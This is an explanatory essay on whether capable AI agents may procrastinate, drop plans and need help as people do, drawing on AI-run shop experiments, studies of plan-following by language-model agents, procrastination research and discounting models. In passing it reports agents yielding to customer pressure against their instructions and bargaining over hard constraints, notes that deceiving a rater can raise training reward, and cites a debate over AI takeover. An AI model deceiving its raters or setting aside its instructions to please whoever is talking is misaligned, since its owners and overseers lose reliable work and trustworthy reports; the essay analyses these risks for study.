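# Why capable AI agents might procrastinate, fail at their plans and need help, as people do

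## The claim and the terms it uses

Some writers suggest that capable AI agents with goals of their own may struggle to carry out their plans, much as people do. Even very intelligent people put off work they mean to do, drop projects halfway and achieve little without help. These writers therefore doubt an assumption behind many arguments about advanced AI, that a system clever enough to work out how to reach a goal will also go and reach it. Work on the question draws on psychology, economics and the philosophy of action, and since 2025 also on records of AI systems that companies have left in charge of something for weeks or months.

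One such record comes from a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a startup that tests the limits of AI agents, opened Andon Market on 1 April 2026 and put an agent called Luna in charge, with $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and the instruction to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, chose the stock, set the prices, hired the staff and wrote an attendance policy. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) that Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training for months but took no contractual action, having lost track of its own policy. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

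The policy was reasonable, and Luna could apply it as soon as someone pointed to it, but never did so unprompted. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, sees this as a persistent weakness in agents, which often fail to act without a direct prompt, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*.

Forgetting may not be the whole explanation. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on reporting by The New York Times, counts 27 late arrivals by staff, and Luna answered each with some version of "no worries". Luna also approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with nobody to open it. The leniency continued after Luna moved to a newer model, Claude Fable 5. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) relays a July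 incident from the lab's blog in which an employee who had promised to be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged "no issue". An agent this forgiving may never have had punctual staff as a goal in the way a strict manager does. If so, the attendance policy was a document Luna could produce on request, and its neglect is weaker evidence about follow-through than it seems.

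### Intelligence, agents and plans

*General intelligence* here means the ability to solve cognitive problems across many domains. The definition doesn't require a system to want anything. The Deep Dish, a personal blog, gives the example of a chatbot, which can solve a broad range of problems but sits idle until a human gives it one.

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions to bring about a goal. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, on how strongly goals direct the system's behaviour, and on affordances, their term for the range of actions open to it. Their example of zero affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be as intelligent as anyone else but cannot act on the world. On this account, a very intelligent system can still be a weak agent because it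 lacks the means to act or pursues its goal only intermittently.

Most of the systems in dispute are *language-model agents*. In these, a language model runs in a loop, acting through tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes the template as a model applied repeatedly to a growing text log of its past actions and observations. The model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, so a long-running agent also needs somewhere to keep notes.

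Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes one such agent, a Claude model that ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for a month in 2025. The model, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, email wholesalers, ask for help by email, talk to customers and set prices. It also had tools for keeping notes, because the shop's full history would not have fit in its context window. It could not do physical work, so people from Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee.

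Developers build these models in two stages. They first train a neural network to predict how pieces of text continue. Since people wrote most of that text, the network learns to imitate people, including what they do badly. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts something, receives a score, and is trained to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may reflect whether human raters liked an answer or whether a task got done. Unlike imitation, this stage selects for results, or for whatever the scoring counts as results.

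*Autonomous goal pursuit* means working towards a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the human supplies an end goal and some constraints, and the system finds the means. A driverless taxi would be of little use if the passenger had to specify every action on the way.

A *plan* is a course of action that an agent chooses because it expects it to reach the goal, and *execution* is carrying out the steps. Some agents never write a plan down. Bengio and colleagues contrast a chess network that proposes a move instantly, with any planning implicit in what it has learned, with a program that searches through possible continuations before it moves. It is hard to say where planning stops and execution begins in the network that moves instantly.

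Abandoning a plan isn't always a failure either. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that an intention, once formed, stands until the agent has a reason to reconsider it. By that standard, dropping a plan is sensible if the facts have changed, so the troubling cases are those where they haven't. For example, an employee asked Claudius why the shop gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to simplify prices and end discount codes, but within days it was offering the codes again. Anthropic reports that customers kept pressing for discounts, but mentions no new fact that would have justified the reversal.

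Researchers can now measure this kind of slippage. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three language models state a plan and then act in a standard loop, choosing one action at a time. The models could see the plan throughout, but nothing enforced it. A rule-based program then checked whether the agent had carried out the declared steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. Between 12% and 68% of runs passed, depending on the model and the test environment. The pass rate was much lower for longer plans. On a set of web-browsing tasks, one model followed 73% of its shortest plans and 6% of those with more than ten steps.

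However, none of the three models was among the strongest of its time, and an agent that departs from a poor plan may be doing the right thing. On simulated household tasks, though, the departures seem to have hurt performance, since success rose from 48% to 92% when Oota and colleagues replaced the generic loop with software that enforced the plan's structure. On a test of real software repairs, the gain was smaller, from 36% to 44%.

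A related finding is called the *knowing-doing gap*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that writes a correct algorithm for a problem but does not follow it when asked to solve the problem itself. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for something similar inside the models. They placed agents in simple grid worlds rendered as text, estimated what the agents took to be true from their reports and internal representations, and separately estimated how much value the agents put on each action. Information about the state of the world and the value of actions was often more reliably present in the agents than reflected in their behaviour. So a bad action does not always mean that the agent lacked the knowledge for a good one.

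### The four premises

The argument that capable agents may fail as people do has four premises.

1. In people, intelligence and execution come apart. Someone can be excellent at solving problems and poor at carrying out plans.
2. Some of the causes of this are not peculiar to human biology.
3. The AI agents that we can foresee will share those causes.
4. Neither the developers nor the agents themselves will remove the causes before the agents become very capable.

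If all four hold, very capable agents may fail at their own plans.

Versions of this claim go back at least to sceptics of superintelligence in the 2010s. One of them, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, offered a brilliant but idle former roommate as a counterexample in 2016. Others emphasise different reasons. Neyer, for example, argues from an agent's dependence on others. By 2026, people who use coding agents every day were also making this complaint.

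The conclusion is only that capable AI agents may procrastinate, fail at their plans and need help, and the premises support little more than that. They don't show how often agents would fail. They also don't imply that an agent that often fails is safe, since a failed attempt can do harm and the agent can try again.

Applying the claim to machines as well as people requires describing the causes of this behavior without mentioning neurons or hormones. One candidate comes from the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who has described willpower as a contest between processes in the brain. Competing processes are easy to imagine in software too. But a description general enough to fit a machine is not evidence that any machine fits it, and much of the disagreement is about how far to take such analogies.

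The claim that the causes will last seems to me the most open to challenge of the four, because several of the gaps described above have proved easy to narrow. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that a model that cannot follow its own algorithm can pass it to an ordinary program interpreter, which runs it correctly and faster. In *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up published in December 2025, Anthropic reported that the office shop's weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared after the company moved Claudius to newer models, gave it better tools (including one for setting itself reminders) and made it follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting them. The agents still needed a great deal of human support, partly for physical work and partly to get them out of trouble with customers.

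Bengio and colleagues argue that even a system that only imitates human goals and ways of thinking could surpass people in executive as well as cognitive capability, because it can run many copies of itself in parallel and pass information between them quickly. For example, one copy could check whether another is finishing its task, while a person who is bad at finishing things has no copy of themselves to do this.

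The evidence also does not match the claim, because the claim is about agents pursuing their own goals and nearly all the records are about goals that someone else assigned. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's troubles came from its training to be helpful, which led it to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, Claudius was steadily trying to please whoever was talking to it, even when this reduced the profit it was instructed to make. An agent that neglects a task it was never much disposed to do is unreliable for its owner, but it would not necessarily neglect a project of its own.

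### Three ways a failing could carry over

Andreas Påhlsson-Notini's essay *Less human AI agents, please*, which Willison (2026) quoted on his blog on 21 April, puts the users' complaint most sharply. Påhlsson-Notini writes that agents are already too human, in the banal sense that they show "lack of stringency, lack of patience, lack of focus", not because they love or fear. They drift towards something familiar when a task is awkward and start to bargain over hard constraints. He attributes these faults to the agents' human origin.

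This matches much of what the shop experiments recorded, but it is only one of three possible explanations. An agent may have copied a failing from human data. It may have the failing because the same kind of cause produces it in agents and in people. Or it may have no such defect, and meet the same obstacles because it acts in the same circumstances, with finite resources in a world that others run. Evidence for one of these explanations is not evidence for the others.

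An AI agent might show a human failing only because it copied the pattern from human text. On 1 April 2025 Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know what triggered this, but Claudius had no body or clothes, so the most likely source is the human text from which the model learned how shopkeepers talk. The episode is decent evidence that human patterns can appear in a system that lacks their usual cause. It is therefore not evidence that the system shares whatever makes people procrastinate. A purely copied failing might also be short-lived. Bengio and colleagues worry that human-like agency will reproduce harmful human tendencies such as deception, and idleness could arise the same way. But reinforcement learning would presumably discourage idleness more than deception, because deceiving a rater can raise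 the score, while leaving work undone rarely does.

A shared cause is different from copying. Suppose that Luna's attendance policy had fallen outside the text it was working from when the employee came in late. People often forget things for a similar reason, because they store more than they can attend to at one time. An agent trained entirely in simulation, which had never seen a human sentence, would have the same trouble if it had the same sort of memory. So if this is what happened to Luna, it is not a sign of copying, and cleaner training text would not have helped, though a better way of bringing stored rules to the agent's attention might have.

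In practice it is hard to tell whether an AI system is biased because it mimics biased human text or because its limited computation leads it to take shortcuts. *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* (2025) tested AI systems on software-engineering dilemmas for eight biases known from people. For five of them, susceptibility grew with the amount of reasoning a problem required. People also rely more on shortcuts as problems get harder. The result is consistent with both explanations, and the study does not establish which is right. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) adds other possible causes, including the wording of prompts, failures to retrieve stored information and the limits of an agent's tools. It also warns against treating such biases as proof that a machine thinks like a person.

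The term "knowing-doing gap" can cover several causes. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found that this gap was the main source of error for every strong system on one benchmark, but that its causes varied with the system and the situation. Sometimes the system failed to combine facts it had read correctly, sometimes an irrelevant cue distracted it, and sometimes it chose the wrong next sub-goal. None of these is obviously what happens when a person puts off a tax return they know is due.

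Circumstances can stop a plan even when the agent has no defect. Agents increasingly pass physical tasks to people, as Noema's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* describes, and must wait for the result. When Claudius ran out of drinks, it could order more within minutes, but the fridge stayed empty until somebody from Andon Labs came by to fill it. A flawless planner with perfect discipline would have waited just as long, so the delay isn't evidence of a human-like weakness in the model. A robot that could stack shelves would have ended the delay without any change to the model's training.

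## Intelligence and follow-through in people

One clever person who never finishes anything is enough to show that intelligent people can fail to follow through, but not how often they do. If such people were rare, they would be a poor guide to what capable AI agents will do. Psychologists have gathered a lot of evidence on how closely intelligence and follow-through are related, much of it in research on procrastination.

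### Procrastination and intelligence

*The Nature of Procrastination* (Piers Steel, 2007) combined the results of 216 works. It defines procrastination as voluntarily delaying an intended task despite expecting to be worse off for the delay. Someone who waits for better information is not procrastinating, nor is someone who never meant to do the task.

Steel averaged the studies' correlations between procrastination and other measures. Correlations range from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means that people who score high on one measure don't tend to score either high or low on the other.

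| Measure compared with procrastination | Average correlation | Samples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence or academic aptitude | .03 | 14 | 2,151 |
| Conscientiousness | −.62 | 20 | 4,012 |
| Distractibility | .45 | 13 | 2,232 |
| Impulsiveness | .41 | 22 | 4,005 |
| Amount of work intended | −.03 | 8 | 1,017 |
| Shortfall between intended and actual work | .29 | 6 | 533 |

Conscientiousness is the personality trait of being organised, hard-working and dependable. The first two figures imply different rates of procrastination. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about 51% of the more intelligent half of people will procrastinate more than the typical person, but only about 29% of the more conscientious half will.

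The link with conscientiousness explains less than it seems to, because conscientiousness questionnaires partly measure procrastination. One widely used scale includes the item "Before working, I waste time". Steel regards procrastination as the most central facet of the trait, so explaining procrastination by a lack of conscientiousness is nearly circular. Harsh self-judgment doesn't fully account for the link, though, since one study that used ratings by others found almost the same correlation.

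Intelligent people procrastinate about as much as everyone else, as the near-zero correlation shows, despite the stereotype of the idle genius. The 95% confidence interval runs only from −.03 to .09, so chance is unlikely to explain the lack of a strong correlation. But a correlation can miss a nonlinear relationship. Most of the studies also used young university students, who probably differ less in intelligence than the population does. Steel corrected for this narrower range, but no correction can reveal a pattern that appears only among people nobody studied.

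Ability might also affect procrastination in two opposite ways that cancel out. Steel describes an experiment in which extremely optimistic people were more likely to put off an unpleasant task, because they thought they could delay and still finish in time. A bright student may think the same and be right more often. If ability helps people to organise their work but also lets them get away with starting late, its overall correlation with procrastination could be near zero.

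People who delay a task often still complete it well. Students who procrastinate tend to do worse academically, but the correlation is weak, averaging −.19 across 41 samples. Plenty of students who start an essay three days before the deadline hand in a decent one.

For the argument about AI agents, the figures on intended work may matter more than the one on intelligence. Procrastinators plan about as much work as other people but do less than they planned. The shortfall is larger when they plan two weeks ahead than when they plan one. It shrinks as the deadline approaches, and at the end procrastinators do more than they intended. This evidence is more limited than the evidence on intelligence, with six samples and 533 people for the shortfall, but it suggests that many procrastinators have the goal they neglect.

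### From intention to action

People who aren't habitual procrastinators fall short of their intentions too. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned some participants to a treatment that strengthened an intention, then compared their behaviour with that of untreated participants. Random assignment matters because people who intend to exercise, for example, may differ from others in many ways that also affect whether they exercise. On average the treatments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores spread) and changed behaviour by 0.36.

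That is roughly half as much change in behaviour as in intention, but it does not mean that half of all intentions fail. The result fits fairly well with earlier surveys. *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich et al., 2015) describes an earlier review by Sheeran of 422 studies with 82,107 participants, in which intentions accounted for 28% of the variation in later behaviour, equivalent to a correlation of .53. If behaviour rose in a straight line with intention at that rate, strengthening intentions by 0.66 would change behaviour by 0.35, almost exactly what the experiments found. Both kinds of research therefore suggest that intention is a strong influence on what people do, but only one of several.

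*The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) attributes most of the gap between what people intend and what they do to people who mean to act and don't, rather than to people who act without having meant to. The review covers many reasons for this, and several have nothing to do with a weak will, such as forgetting or lacking money, skill or the cooperation of others. In one experiment, after a delay of only five seconds, 8% of healthy young adults forgot to do something they had intended to do, and 24% forgot when they had to divide their attention.

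These averages show that intending to do something is not enough, but they don't separate people by intelligence, so they can't show whether intelligence helps. Some mental abilities evidently do. Sheeran and Webb cite several studies in which people with weak executive function, roughly the capacity to hold back an automatic response and keep to a task, were worse at turning intentions into action. Researchers measure it with tests such as asking people to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The evidence that follow-through is separate from intelligence concerns general problem-solving ability, and it is strongest for procrastination.

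### Ability and diligence at work

Job performance is a broader test, since doing a job well takes both working out what to do and doing it. Intelligence predicts job performance, though less well than psychologists used to think. An influential 1998 estimate put the correlation at .51, and a later re-analysis of twentieth-century data lowered it to .31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) covers 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and puts it at .22 after statistical corrections (.16 before them). At .22, about 57% of the more intelligent half of a workforce would be in the better-performing half, compared with about 67% at .51.

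Conscientiousness predicts job performance about as well as intelligence does. Martínez, Lado and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the relationship between cognitive intelligence and the big five*, cite estimates of .23 and .26 from ordinary questionnaires, and .39 from questionnaires that make people choose between equally flattering self-descriptions. They also cite the largest meta-analysis so far of intelligence and personality, in which intelligence and conscientiousness correlated at only .01, so employers who test only for intelligence learn almost nothing about how conscientious an applicant is. In their own analysis, adding personality measures to intelligence improved the prediction of job performance.

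Conscientious students also tend to do better academically. *Big five personality traits and performance*, a synthesis by Zell and Lesick of more than 50 meta-analyses, puts the association of conscientiousness with academic performance at .28 and with job performance at .20. The synthesis draws on 2,028 studies with 554,778 participants, according to PsyPost's *Synthesis of over 50 meta-analyses examines link between Big Five personality* (2022). Poropat's *A Meta-Analysis of the Five-Factor Model of Personality and Academic Performance* (2009) reports that, where researchers could check, the link between conscientiousness and grades was largely independent of intelligence.

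These comparisons may overstate the importance of conscientiousness. Kepes and McDaniel, in *The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance*, argue that the published figures for it are too high. The figures for intelligence may be too low. Much of the research measures performance by supervisors' ratings, and *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (2023) argues that correlations with such ratings leave out how intelligence helps people acquire and use job knowledge, which was the best predictor of performance in one earlier analysis. If that argument is right, some of what looks like experience or skill is partly an indirect effect of intelligence.

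Martínez and colleagues report that in more complex jobs, intelligence predicts performance better and conscientiousness predicts it less well. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on the human evidence, because the plans people worry about in advanced AI, such as running a company or acquiring power, are among the most complex kinds of work. Still, even at the higher estimates, many intelligent people perform badly and many less intelligent people perform well.

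### The idle roommate

In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he gave in Zagreb and published on his website Idle Words, Maciej Cegłowski argues against the idea that a superintelligent machine would be likely to take over the world. One of his examples is a roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who did nothing but lie around, smoke cannabis and play World of Warcraft. Cegłowski thinks that people who expect any intelligent agent to want to improve itself, let alone conquer the galaxy, are making unwarranted assumptions about its motivation. He suggests that an AI might do hardly anything.

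The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, answered him in 2017 with *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. The response accepts that people are not maximisers, meaning agents that always choose whatever scores highest on some measure, and takes this as a hopeful sign that engineers could build AI systems with limited tasks. But MIRI does not expect such systems to appear by default. Companies can make money from systems that solve more problems more quickly and reliably, and have no comparable reason to build one that only plays video games. Maximisation is also easier to specify than laziness. Economists, game theorists and AI researchers all use mathematical models of maximisers, but nobody has a comparably simple recipe for an agent that wants only a little.

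Both sides are mainly arguing about what an AI would want. Cegłowski doesn't say whether his roommate wanted more than he had. If the roommate wanted to play World of Warcraft all day, he was following through on his plan and lacked only ambition. If he meant every week to apply for jobs and never did, he was failing at a goal he had. An observer might not be able to tell the two cases apart for years.

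An AI with modest goals would be content to stay where it is, while an AI that fails at ambitious goals might keep trying. The claim that capable agents will fail as people do concerns only failures at goals the agent has, so the roommate supports it only if he has ambitions that he is failing to achieve.

In Steel's data, procrastinators intend about as much work as others do, which suggests that human procrastination is not just modest ambition. This makes the data better evidence than the roommate. But the average correlation between procrastination and the need for achievement was −.44, so procrastinators tend to care less about achieving things, and some of what looks like a failure to follow through may be a lack of interest.

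MIRI's reply works well against an argument from modest goals, but some of its points apply less well to failed goals. The observation that people are not maximisers applies least, because an agent can aim for as much as possible and still carry out its plans badly. The point about specification has a similar weakness, because describing what an agent should maximise is much easier than building an agent that reliably does it. Anyone could have written down "win at Go" as an objective long before AlphaGo, the program that MIRI cites as an example of fast machine learning, could beat a top player. A system can also end up neglecting its work without anyone having specified laziness.

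The commercial argument carries over best. A company that sells agents has at least as much reason to fix one that drops tasks halfway as one with too little ambition, since customers will notice both. MIRI lists reliability among the things developers have an incentive to improve. Developers may not succeed, and the incentive applies most directly to tasks customers set, rather than to any goals an agent might have of its own. Still, the incentive puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts that the failings will last.

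Cegłowski also jokes that an AI built to maximise paper clips would probably spend its time writing poems about them. MIRI replies that an agent should prefer building a factory to writing poetry if it compares them by how many paper clips it expects from each. This is right for the agent MIRI assumes, whose choices follow its evaluations, as they do in a program that scores each option and picks the highest. But people often don't choose the option they judge best, and the grid-world experiments on the gap between belief and action suggest that language-model agents may not either.

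### Mice, pigeons and people

A critic can accept all of these figures and still doubt that we can learn much from them about very capable machines. Everyone in the studies had a human brain, and the differences between human brains are small compared with the difference between a human and a mouse. MIRI cites the fact that people can build submarines and particle accelerators while mice can't as evidence that some problem-solving abilities are very general, because humans cannot have evolved separate abilities for marine engineering and particle physics. Mice fail at these tasks because they lack the ability, not because they procrastinate. If an AI system were as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, a weak correlation among university students would be a poor basis for predicting what it could achieve.

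This seems largely correct, and it limits what the human evidence can show. Comparing species may even suggest that intelligence and execution grow together, since people can work on one project for decades and mice can't. But evolution shaped both capacities in humans, so the comparison doesn't show that more intelligence alone would improve execution. A system trained mainly to solve problems might gain much more intelligence than ability to execute.

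Some evidence also suggests that a large gain in intelligence can leave a particular failing in place. Steel describes experiments by James Mazur in which pigeons put off a small amount of work, even though they had to do much more later for the same reward. People are vastly more intelligent than pigeons, yet Steel cites estimates that about 15–20% of adults procrastinate chronically. The pigeons' delay may not be procrastination in the full sense, because they probably do not expect to be worse off. Still, the similarity suggests that the tendency may come from how an animal weighs effort now against effort later, which greater problem-solving ability does not necessarily change.

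The first premise holds in a fairly narrow form. Intelligent people can be bad at carrying out plans they sincerely hold, and general intelligence barely predicts who will procrastinate. It does help people do their jobs, probably more so in complex ones. An agent's intelligence alone is therefore not enough reason to expect it to do what it has planned, but the premise gives no reason to expect a much more intelligent agent to fail as often as people do. That would depend on what causes the failures. A better memory might help an agent that loses track of its plans, as Luna may have done. But if people delay because they mind effort today more than effort next month, a better memory would not stop them from delaying.

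## Procrastination and preferences that change with time

Economists have a standard model of an agent that minds effort today more than effort next month. It describes only how the agent weighs costs and benefits at different times, so it applies to a program as easily as to a person. If the model explains much human procrastination, then at least one cause of procrastination doesn't depend on biology. There is little evidence on whether any AI agent has such preferences.

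### Waiting and procrastinating

Delay is often sensible. A shop manager who expects wholesale prices to fall on Friday does well to hold back Wednesday's order. Steel's definition of procrastination requires that someone expects to be worse off for the delay, which an observer can rarely see. A related test is whether the agent's earlier self would have wanted the delay if it had known everything the agent knows now. The manager's earlier self would have. If the earlier self would have objected, the agent's preferences have changed. Preferences are *time-inconsistent* when the later self will reject the plan that the present self thinks best, even though it has learned nothing new.

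*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) makes this distinction formally by defining a plan as a rule that gives an action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. "Order on Wednesday unless a price cut is coming" is a single plan, and the manager still follows it by not ordering when a price cut is coming.

### Two ways to discount the future

An agent discounts the future when it gives a reward less weight the later it arrives. In the usual formula, called exponential or geometric discounting, a reward t days away is worth δᵗ times its face value, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 when it is one day away and 8.1 when it is two days away. Each extra day of delay removes a tenth of the remaining value.

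Under hyperbolic discounting, each further day of delay removes a smaller fraction of a reward's value. In the simplest form, the weight after t days is 1/(1+t), so a reward counts in full today, for a half tomorrow, for a third the day after and for a quarter the day after that. The first day of delay removes half the value, while the third removes only a quarter of what is left. Economists often use curves of this shape to describe people's choices. Lattimore and Hutter mention that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow.

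*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the example of an agent that multiplies the value of a reward t days away by 1/(1+t). The agent knows on Monday that it will have a choice between a reward of 16 on Tuesday and one of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, the 16 is worth 8 to it and the 30 is worth 10, so it hopes to wait. On Tuesday, the 16 is worth 16 and the 30 is worth 15, so it takes the 16.

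The agent's choice changes overnight even though it has learned nothing new. On Monday it gives Wednesday two-thirds as much weight as Tuesday, but by Tuesday it gives Wednesday only half as much. The smaller sum is about 53% of the larger, which lies between those two fractions, so the agent prefers the larger sum on Monday and the smaller one on Tuesday. An exponential discounter would compare 16δ with 30δ² on Monday and 16 with 30δ on Tuesday. Monday's values are Tuesday's multiplied by δ, so it would make the same choice on both days whatever δ is.

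Miller and Yampolskiy stress that rationality doesn't require exponential discounting. Paul Samuelson, who introduced the formula in 1937, called its assumptions arbitrary. An agent with shifting weights can have orderly preferences at each moment and always do what it most prefers at the time. Economists would call that agent rational, although it cannot count on its future self to carry out its plans.

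### A chore that never gets done

The same weights that make the agent in that example take a reward too early can also make an agent put off unpleasant work. Suppose a chore brings a loss of 10 on the day the agent does it and a gain of 16 a day later. Doing it today is worth −10 + 16/2 = −2. Doing it tomorrow is worth −10/2 + 16/3, or about 0.33, and doing it in two days is worth −10/3 + 16/4, or about 0.67. Never doing it is worth 0.

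| When the agent does the chore | Hyperbolic, 1/(1+t) | Exponential, δ = 0.9 | Exponential, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | −2.00 | 4.40 | −2.00 |
| Tomorrow | 0.33 | 3.96 | −1.00 |
| In two days | 0.67 | 3.56 | −0.50 |
| In three days | 0.70 | 3.21 | −0.25 |
| In four days | 0.67 | 2.89 | −0.13 |

The hyperbolic agent plans to do the chore in three days. When the third day comes, doing the chore that day is worth −2 and the best date is again three days off, so the agent keeps postponing the chore and never does it.

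Neither exponential agent behaves like this. The patient one does the chore at once, since waiting only shrinks the benefit. The impatient one never does it and never plans to. Like the hyperbolic agent, the impatient one halves the value of anything a day away. But the hyperbolic agent discounts each day after that much less, so the chore always looks to it worth doing soon.

The agent's intention to do the chore also depends on a mistake about itself. Economists call an agent *naive* if it expects its later selves to carry out its present plan, and *sophisticated* if it foresees that they won't. In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, a naive person plays video games today, sincerely intending to clean the room tomorrow, and puts it off again the next day. A sophisticated person might clean half the room today, or promise a roommate $1,000 if the room is still dirty after tomorrow.

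Self-knowledge helps an agent with some chores but not others. A sophisticated agent won't do the chore in the table either, because doing it today is worth less than nothing whatever its later selves do. But it doesn't expect to do it, and would give up a little value for a way to commit itself. If the chore's reward is 24 instead, doing it today is worth 2 and doing it tomorrow is worth 3, so a naive agent still puts it off every day. A sophisticated agent realises that endless postponement is worth 0 and works out which of its later selves will act. It will accept a delay of at most four days, because a longer one is worth less than the 2 it would get by acting today.

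In this second case, experience could cure the procrastination without any change in the agent's preferences. Someone who has put off the same job for forty days has reason to expect that they will put it off again. An AI agent that kept no record of its earlier sessions would lack this evidence, so it would start each day as naive as before.

The model fits Steel's definition only loosely, because a naive agent never expects to be worse off for the delay. It thinks each postponement makes it better off, even though the delay conflicts with its earlier plans. Someone who puts off a job while thinking they ought to start now has a different failing, weakness of will.

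### Which preferences stay consistent

Lattimore and Hutter give an exact condition for time consistency. Write d(k, t) for the weight that an agent at time k puts on a reward at time t. The agent is time-consistent if and only if, for each k, there is a single number a(k) such that d(k, t) = a(k) × d(1, t) for every t ≥ k. As time passes, the agent may scale its weights on the remaining rewards, but only all by the same factor.

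Exponential discounting keeps the relative weights of future dates fixed, because each day that passes multiplies the weight on every future date by the same 1/δ. With weights of 1/(1+t), where t is the number of days away, the relative weights change. Between Monday and Tuesday, the weight on Tuesday doubles from 1/2 to 1, while the weight on Wednesday rises only by half, from 1/3 to 1/2.

If the weight on a reward depends only on how far off it is, exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads an agent to revise its plans merely because time has passed, as Robert Strotz showed in 1955. Other kinds also work if the weights belong to calendar dates. For example, an agent that cares equally about everything until the end of the year, and about nothing afterwards, never has to revise its plans. Miller and Yampolskiy's proposed repair for a hyperbolic agent also ties the weights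 to dates. The agent changes its goals so that it keeps counting time from the day of the change. If it did this on Monday, then on Tuesday it would still value the reward of 16 at 8 and the reward of 30 at 10, and it would wait for the larger one. They also suggest reasons why an AI might not repair itself, for example because its creators had blocked changes to its goals.

Miller and Yampolskiy think that if an AI's goals emerge unpredictably from its code, they will almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting the future are inconsistent. This argument seems weak, because training does not pick a discount function at random. Lattimore and Hutter say exponential discounting is the most commonly used kind, although a system trained with it may not discount that way itself. Miller and Yampolskiy also point out that an agent able to borrow and lend at a given interest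 rate will discount money exponentially. On Tuesday such an agent could choose the 30, borrow against it and have more than 16 to spend that day, unless the interest rate was extremely high. AI agents won't automatically be consistent, but we can learn little about how often they will be inconsistent by counting possible discount functions.

Small departures from consistency also do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that when an agent's weights stay close to consistent, its later choices are at most slightly worse by the standards of its first self, so rounding errors, for example, cannot cause serious procrastination.

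A short planning horizon can cause procrastination. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that may stop at any step and collect a single reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. The agent gives equal weight to the present step and the next, and ignores everything later. At the first step it waits for 2/3, at the second it waits for 3/4, and so on, so it never collects anything. An exponential discounter with a discount factor of 0.9 per step would stop at the third step.

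If the short-sighted agent understood its own future behaviour, it would act by the second step. Lattimore and Hutter treat its successive selves as players in a game and find two stable arrangements. In one, the agent acts at any odd-numbered step it reaches, and in the other, at any even-numbered step. The first self does better under the second arrangement, with a reward of 2/3. Game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead, but Lattimore and Hutter say that serious trouble of this kind seems rare in practice, presumably because few games reward waiting in this way.

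### A simulated procrastinator

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, gave agents different discount functions and ran them in a very simple world that they modelled perfectly, so ignorance could not explain their choices. At each step, an agent could take 4 points and return to the start, or move along a path that gave nothing for five steps and 1,000 points on the sixth. Over 200 steps, always following the path gave 33,000 points, while always taking the 4 points gave 792.

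The exponential agents always followed their plans, although the most impatient of them took the small reward every time. For the hyperbolic agents, Lamont and colleagues used the weight 1/(1+κt), in which a larger κ should mean steeper discounting. With κ at 1.8, they counted 200 inconsistent actions. At every step the agent planned to take 4 points now and then follow the path to the 1,000 points, so it kept putting off that path and ended with 792 points.

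However, the behaviour at κ = 1.8 does not seem to follow from the formula and payoffs printed in the paper. By hand calculation, starting along the path at once is worth 1,000/(1 + 1.8 × 5) = 100, while taking the 4 points first is worth 4 + 1,000/(1 + 1.8 × 6), or about 88.75. So the agent should have started immediately, as it should have at every value of κ that Lamont and colleagues tried, from 1 to 3. Delay becomes the better choice only when κ is around 8 or more.

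The reported effect is also the reverse of what the formula implies. The agents took the small reward when κ was low and followed the path when it was high. Perhaps the program used a different formula from the printed one, or the agents misjudged the options because they planned by random search.

The printed formula can still produce this kind of procrastination. With κ at 10, starting at once is worth about 19.6, starting after one small reward about 20.4, and starting after two about 18.4. An agent with those values would plan to start after one small reward, as Lamont and colleagues recorded, and would never begin. The simulation is therefore a fair illustration of the theory, but its threshold of 1.8 is not reliable.

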